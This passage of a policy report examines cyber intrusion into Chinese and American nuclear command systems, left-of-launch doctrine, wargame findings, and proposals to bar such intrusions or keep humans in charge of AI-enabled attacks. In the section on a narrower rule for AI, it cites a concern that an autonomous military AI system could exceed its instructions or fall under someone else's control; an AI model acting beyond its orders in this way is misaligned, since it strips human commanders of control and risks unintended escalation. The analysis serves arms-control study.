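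American analysts linked the accusation to left of launch. The Washington Times (2025) reported that defense analysts considered it a significant clue to the secret American program, since Chinese missiles use BeiDou for position and timing. The newspaper did not name those analysts or a source for its suggestion that AI could help redirect Chinese missiles at Beijing, and the experts it quoted by name discussed left of launch only in general terms.

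Even if the accusation is accurate, an intelligence agency has many other reasons to want access to a center that serves a whole economy. The case is better evidence of how ambiguous an intrusion can be than of an American plan against China's deterrent. But a Chinese planner could also have read what American commanders were saying that autumn. In September, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said he wanted to move missile defense "eventually left of launch", partly through more sophisticated cyberattacks. When asked how left of launch would fit into Golden Dome, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force said he couldn't talk about it.

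### Artificial intelligence

Chinese authors writing about military AI in 2025 and 2026, including Ding and Jiang, have worried mainly about software that finds missiles and seem to have published little on AI-assisted intrusion into nuclear command. In their May 2025 statement, the Chinese and Russian governments mention military AI only as a subject for further cooperation.

In the 2021 study that is still the fullest treatment with Chinese co-authors, Perkovich and colleagues are as concerned about AI inside a country's own command system as about AI used by an intruder. They expect AI to make NC3 harder for its own operators to understand. Operators who cannot explain what a system has done will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack. Operators would have even less time to tell the difference if AI speeds up American nuclear decisions as much as some Chinese military researchers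 fear.

Schneider considers cyberattacks that exploit trust in data the most likely to cause escalation. That would make AI-based warning a sensitive target, because leaders who rely on software to interpret sensor data have fewer ways to check the result themselves.

### Reasons for doubt

Lindsay (2019) stresses in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that gaining hidden control of a nuclear command system is very hard. Even an attacker that gets in will struggle to predict the effects of its attack. These systems combine old and new equipment that engineers have modified piecemeal for decades, and few people in the country that owns them understand the whole. An attacker might disable less than it intended, or disable something it did not know was connected. Testing the attack in advance would risk discovery, and the victim would then repair the weakness.

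Many of the Chinese experts Zhao and Li interviewed were not especially alarmed by cyber threats to nuclear command. Most thought such a threat does not by itself make escalation more likely, because the result depends on how the threatened country responds. It can plan to use its weapons early or build a backup that does not rely on computer networks. Some objected that the case for danger rested on deduction, whereas in practice states have usually been cautious about answering cyberattacks with force. A few thought better communications would help governments manage a crisis.

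Zhao and Li took the danger more seriously, but they judged the wider risks of entanglement "somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe" because China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, its leaders probably decide as a group, and its commanders tend to avoid bold action without clear orders. The Chinese experts they spoke to had complete faith in the promise and said China would never answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

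If China would keep its no-first-use pledge even after a cyber intrusion, the intrusion cannot frighten it into using nuclear weapons first, and the main danger is that its retaliation fails. American analysts who doubt the pledge see more risk of early use. Private remarks by Chinese officials about conventional attacks on their nuclear forces give those doubts some support.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) offers some evidence on how leaders might behave, from a crisis wargame with 580 players. The design was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers compared groups in different conditions without full laboratory controls. They tested whether uncertainty about technology leads to a preemptive attack, whether it leads to restraint, and whether certainty leads to aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces.

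Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, that she generally puts four to six people in a group and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister. At that size, 580 players would form about 100 to 145 groups, each counting as one decision. The players represent a generic national cabinet, not the Politburo Standing Committee or the Central Military Commission.

Schneider and colleagues found that fear about cyber vulnerabilities gave players in their wargame no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons preemptively. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because players who trusted their own access to the enemy's systems favored more aggressive counterforce campaigns. Vulnerability had a slower effect, encouraging players to delegate or automate launch authority. These results count against the scenario in which a government discovers a cyber intrusion and immediately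 launches nuclear weapons. They support the Chinese complaint that American confidence is a threat, though players in a game do not face the real consequences of nuclear war.

### Early-warning counterstrike

Zhao and Li reported in 2017 that some Chinese military experts wanted China to respond to these threats by giving up its low peacetime alert and preparing to launch on warning. Analysts disagree about whether China is now moving toward launch on warning.

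Launching before the attack lands would save missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos, and China could send the order while its command network was still physically intact. But the network would have to work at that moment. If China planned to launch within minutes, an hour's loss of communication could leave it unable to use any of the missiles that the incoming strike destroys, whereas the same outage would only delay retaliation by a force that planned to wait out the attack, since its surviving missiles could still fire when the link returned or an officer arrived with the order.

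Cyber intrusion also makes false alarms more dangerous. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Many analysts think Russia recognized the mistake in time partly because its working warning satellites showed no attack. China now has both satellites and large radars, so it can check one against the other. But if data from both passed through the same corrupted software, both could falsely show an attack, and building more missiles would not correct the error.

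## Proposals to put nuclear command systems off limits

Backup links make a command network harder to break, but they do not help a government that has found an intruder work out what the intruder wants. Some Chinese and American experts have therefore suggested that their governments promise to stay out of each other's NC3. In 2018, James Acton, Tong Zhao and Li Bin published proposals for reducing the risks of entanglement. The most detailed plan is in the 2021 study by Perkovich and colleagues.

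### The four restraints of 2021

The meetings behind the study began in 2017. Its Chinese authors worked at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, Tsinghua University and Xiamen University. The group consulted Zhao and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. On the American side, it consulted Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, and John Davis, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy. Many of these people had direct experience of the subject, but they were not negotiating for their governments.

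Proponents of putting nuclear command systems off limits wanted to prevent escalation that neither side intended. They did not expect any promise to hold once leaders had chosen to fight a large war and were thinking about nuclear weapons.

Their most ambitious proposal was to ban cyber intrusion into core NC3, the parts that serve nuclear forces most directly. The ban would cover spying as well as sabotage. Each government could still watch the other's nuclear forces by means such as satellites, but could not break into these networks to do it. It would also have to take care that malicious software it released elsewhere did not spread into these networks.

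Under a second restraint, each country would declare that, in a conflict, only the authority that can approve nuclear use may approve a deliberate attack on the other's nuclear weapons or NC3. According to the study, such decisions have always belonged to the top leadership, but it is not clear whether that includes decisions about cyberattacks.

The third would protect satellites that matter for NC3, such as those that warn of missile launches. It could ban every kind of attack on them or only some, for instance forbidding spoofing, which feeds a satellite system false signals, but allowing jamming, which blocks real ones. Neither government would have to define the limits of its NC3.

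Under the fourth, each government would control third parties whose hacking could set off a crisis. These include groups it directs, anyone operating from its territory, users of tools it developed, and allies over whom it has considerable influence.

Chinese participants generally welcomed the ban on intrusion, while most of the Americans thought it inadvisable or impractical. The Americans said that Chinese action against third parties would help build trust, but the Chinese doubted that such commitments were feasible in the political climate of the time.

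### Three ways to define the ban

Perkovich and colleagues offered three versions of the ban, which differ in how much each side must reveal.

In the first, the two governments agree on a general description of what is off limits. It could include command posts, warning satellites and radars, the weapons themselves, the links between all these and the national leadership, and even power supplies. The study ranks this version as the hardest to achieve. The description would reveal no locations, but each side would have to work out which of the other's networks fit it.

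In the second, each government names some of its own systems and gives the other the list. If a government kept its list secret, it would have to accept that the other might enter a core system by mistake without breaking the promise. The drawback for China is that a list of its most important command links would be very useful to American war planners if the promise failed.

The third version requires no disclosure in advance. If a government finds an intrusion in a core system and thinks the other side is responsible, it complains to the other side. The intruder must then withdraw immediately unless it can offer a reassuring explanation. If the accused government was not responsible, it can help find out who was. This version does not stop undetected intrusions, and each complaint reveals one sensitive system and shows the intruder that its methods can now be detected.

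Any of these proposals could apply in peacetime only. China mainly fears a disarming attack in a crisis or war, but a peacetime ban that Washington obeyed would hamper that too, because attackers usually need to get into a network long before they use it.

### The case for a ban

The Chinese participants thought the United States could attack command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and would be inclined to do so in a war. They believed a credible US promise not to attack these systems would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and put its forces on higher alert. They added that China was not inclined to attack American NC3, because they doubted it could do so as effectively. If they were right, China would give up less than the United States under a mutual pledge.

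Washington would still benefit if China felt less need to launch on warning and if Chinese leaders kept control of their weapons during a war. According to the study, a disabled command system could prevent leaders from taking back launch authority they had delegated, reversing an order to escalate or stopping an unauthorized launch. The study says many strategists see no benefit for either country in crippling the other's nuclear command except in the most extreme circumstances. A government that shares this view and plans no disarming attack would give up little by making the promise.

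The other main argument for a ban is that it would reduce misreadings, since [an intrusion meant for spying can look like preparation for an attack](#). How much it would help depends on whether the victim believes the promise, because a ban would mean fewer intrusions but could make each one more alarming. Suppose China finds ten intrusions over several years, of which eight are American spying, one is American preparation for an attack and one comes from another country. If China can't tell them apart, each has a one-in-ten chance of being preparation for an attack. If the United States stopped spying but secretly kept preparing, China would find only two intrusions, each with a one-in-two chance. If the United States stopped both, only the other country's intrusion would remain, but China would look elsewhere for the culprit only if it trusted Washington.

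### American objections and Chinese replies

The Americans' main concern was deterrence. They assumed that China would start a war, and they did not want to give up ways of limiting its use of conventional or nuclear missiles. According to the study, the United States, if it had to, would probably attack China's retaliatory force first with cyber and conventional weapons, to give American and allied forces time to reverse early Chinese gains. If so, the promise would rule out something the United States might actually do. The Americans' reluctance also reinforced the Chinese belief that cyber operations could be harder to detect and more widely effective than other kinds of attack.

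Verification is at least as hard. Satellites can count silos, but no inspector can establish that a government has no hidden access to another country's networks. The Americans also doubted that China would make and keep such a promise, and they regard its no-first-use pledge as unverifiable too.

These doubts matter most for a ban that a country would have to rely on for its survival. China would still need backup links and enough missiles, whatever Washington promised. The notice procedure requires less trust because the victim's own technicians detect the violation and can see whether the intruder seems to leave, though they might miss a second, better hidden way in.

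More trust would not solve the problem of systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If core NC3 included the links that nuclear and conventional brigades share, the United States would have to leave alone much of the network that directs conventional missiles at its forces, and China would have a reason to send more conventional orders over protected links. If core NC3 included only systems reserved for nuclear forces, the ban would not cover many of the most likely misunderstandings. Two of the four scenarios that the study identifies as most worrying involve shared systems. In one, an intruder spies on such a system. In the other, an attack meant to weaken conventional forces also damages nuclear command.

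A ban would also deprive both sides of the warning that spying on NC3 can provide. The American experts suggested keeping the option of intrusion but examining it more carefully, through classified studies and exercises that bring together cyber operators, nuclear operators and policymakers. The study also recommends that senior officials review the risks of cyber operations before approving them. Each country could do this alone and in secret, so it needs no verification, but it would reassure the other side only if they heard about it.

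The last American objection was that little could be done while Beijing neither acknowledged having offensive cyber capabilities nor showed willingness to discuss their use. Beijing wanted Washington to admit that American cyber capabilities were superior and that American strategy could threaten China's retaliatory force. Some established Chinese experts opposed discussing military cyber doctrine until the two countries agreed on basic issues such as cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state governs the internet within its borders. Leading American experts thought China's professed wish for a purely peaceful cyberspace was naive, duplicitous or both.

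Chinese participants were cautious partly because they thought the United States, as the stronger party, might gain more from talking. In the traditional Chinese view, secrecy also helps make up for weakness. Some participants disagreed, arguing that a weaker country's secrecy could embolden the stronger one to overreact in a conflict. Perkovich and colleagues advised against preconditions, since China had already said publicly that its military has cyber forces. Everyone in the project still wanted talks on cyber risks to NC3 to begin quickly.

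### The demand for mutual vulnerability

Many Chinese experts care less about a rule on networks than about whether the United States accepts that China can retaliate. Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, complains that Washington has consistently refused to promise not to attack China's retaliatory force, and partly attributes its unwillingness to recognize mutual vulnerability to domestic politics. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, also cites left of launch as one of the American policies that blur the line between cyber offense and defense.

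According to Perkovich and colleagues, Chinese officials think the two sides must build trust before they can settle concrete disputes, while American officials think concrete acts of restraint create trust. Beijing therefore tends to want recognition before technical rules, while Washington tends to want the rules first.

A ban on disabling nuclear command systems is closely related to Beijing's demand that Washington accept mutual vulnerability. A government that agrees to such a ban gives up one way of escaping retaliation. If Washington accepted mutual vulnerability, it would have little reason to keep that option. As long as it does not, even a narrow ban concedes part of what Beijing wants, which may explain why American experts resisted a measure that its supporters consider modest.

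The 2021 study outlines a trade. The United States would make clear that it cannot escape Chinese retaliation and would act accordingly. In return, China would show it understands that stability rules out changing borders or territorial control by force. Taiwan makes this difficult because Beijing regards the island as its own territory and has never renounced the use of force.

US recognition of mutual vulnerability might also reassure China less than its advocates hope. Chinese observers told the project that American policy changes with each administration, and some reject mutually assured destruction, the Cold War form of mutual vulnerability, as "an aggressive way of thinking".

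In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Arms control specialists generally use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first. The leaders tied the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity", which does not mean that each accepts the other's ability to retaliate.

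### A narrower rule for AI

In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, published proposals that avoid much of this argument. They appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* and grew out of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons.

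Both proposals restrict who may decide on an attack. The 2021 ban would put the target itself off limits, whoever gave the order.

| Operation against core NC3 | 2021 ban | 2026 AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| An officer orders hackers to spy | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An officer orders an attack that uses AI | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An AI system attacks without a human decision | Forbidden | Forbidden |
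| An AI system spies without a human decision | Forbidden | Unclear |

The narrower rule is easier for Washington to accept because it leaves American war plans intact. Each government also has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear crisis. Sisson worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an ordered attack. But the rule does not address a deliberate American attack on China's deterrent, which Chinese strategists have written about for two decades, so Jiang's own complaint about left of launch would stand even if both governments adopted it.

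Verification is no easier, because the victim of an intrusion could rarely tell whether a human had approved it, and a government caught in a deliberate attack could blame its software. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they do not use the same words for different practices. For example, one military might require an officer to approve every attack, while another might let an officer approve a whole class of targets weeks ahead.

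Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side can tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman writes that no one in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. Such a delay would also undermine the notice version of the 2021 ban, which depends on a rapid answer.

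### What the governments have agreed

Neither government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals when AsiaOne reported on them in mid-September. The official agreements so far concern human control and communication, and their publicly reported terms do not mention cyber operations against NC3.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle applies to a country's orders to its own nuclear forces. American hackers who disabled a Chinese launch network would not violate it, even if they used AI, because they would not be using a nuclear weapon.

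Trump and Xi went further on communication at their Washington summit in September 2026. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In principle, a government could use it to report that one of its AI systems had strayed into the other's nuclear network. An intrusion by human hackers would not obviously qualify, and the victim might not know whether hackers or an AI system had caused the intrusion it found.

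At the same summit the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's one-page statement as light on details. A rule about NC3 would fit more naturally in the memorandum than in an AI channel. Perkovich and colleagues had already suggested using the existing hotline between the two defense ministries for cyber problems involving nuclear command.

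Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding is closest to Sisson and Jiang's proposal, since an attack on a nuclear command system would presumably count as a major operation. Spying on such a system might not, and a human could still order either.

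The planned AI dialogue has met at least once, during the September trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The next session was due by November. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming, and there appears to be no public report of a separate session since.

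The September session was part of talks led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handle finance and trade. A discussion of NC3 would need different people. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry is responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. The US government has no equivalent office and divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.
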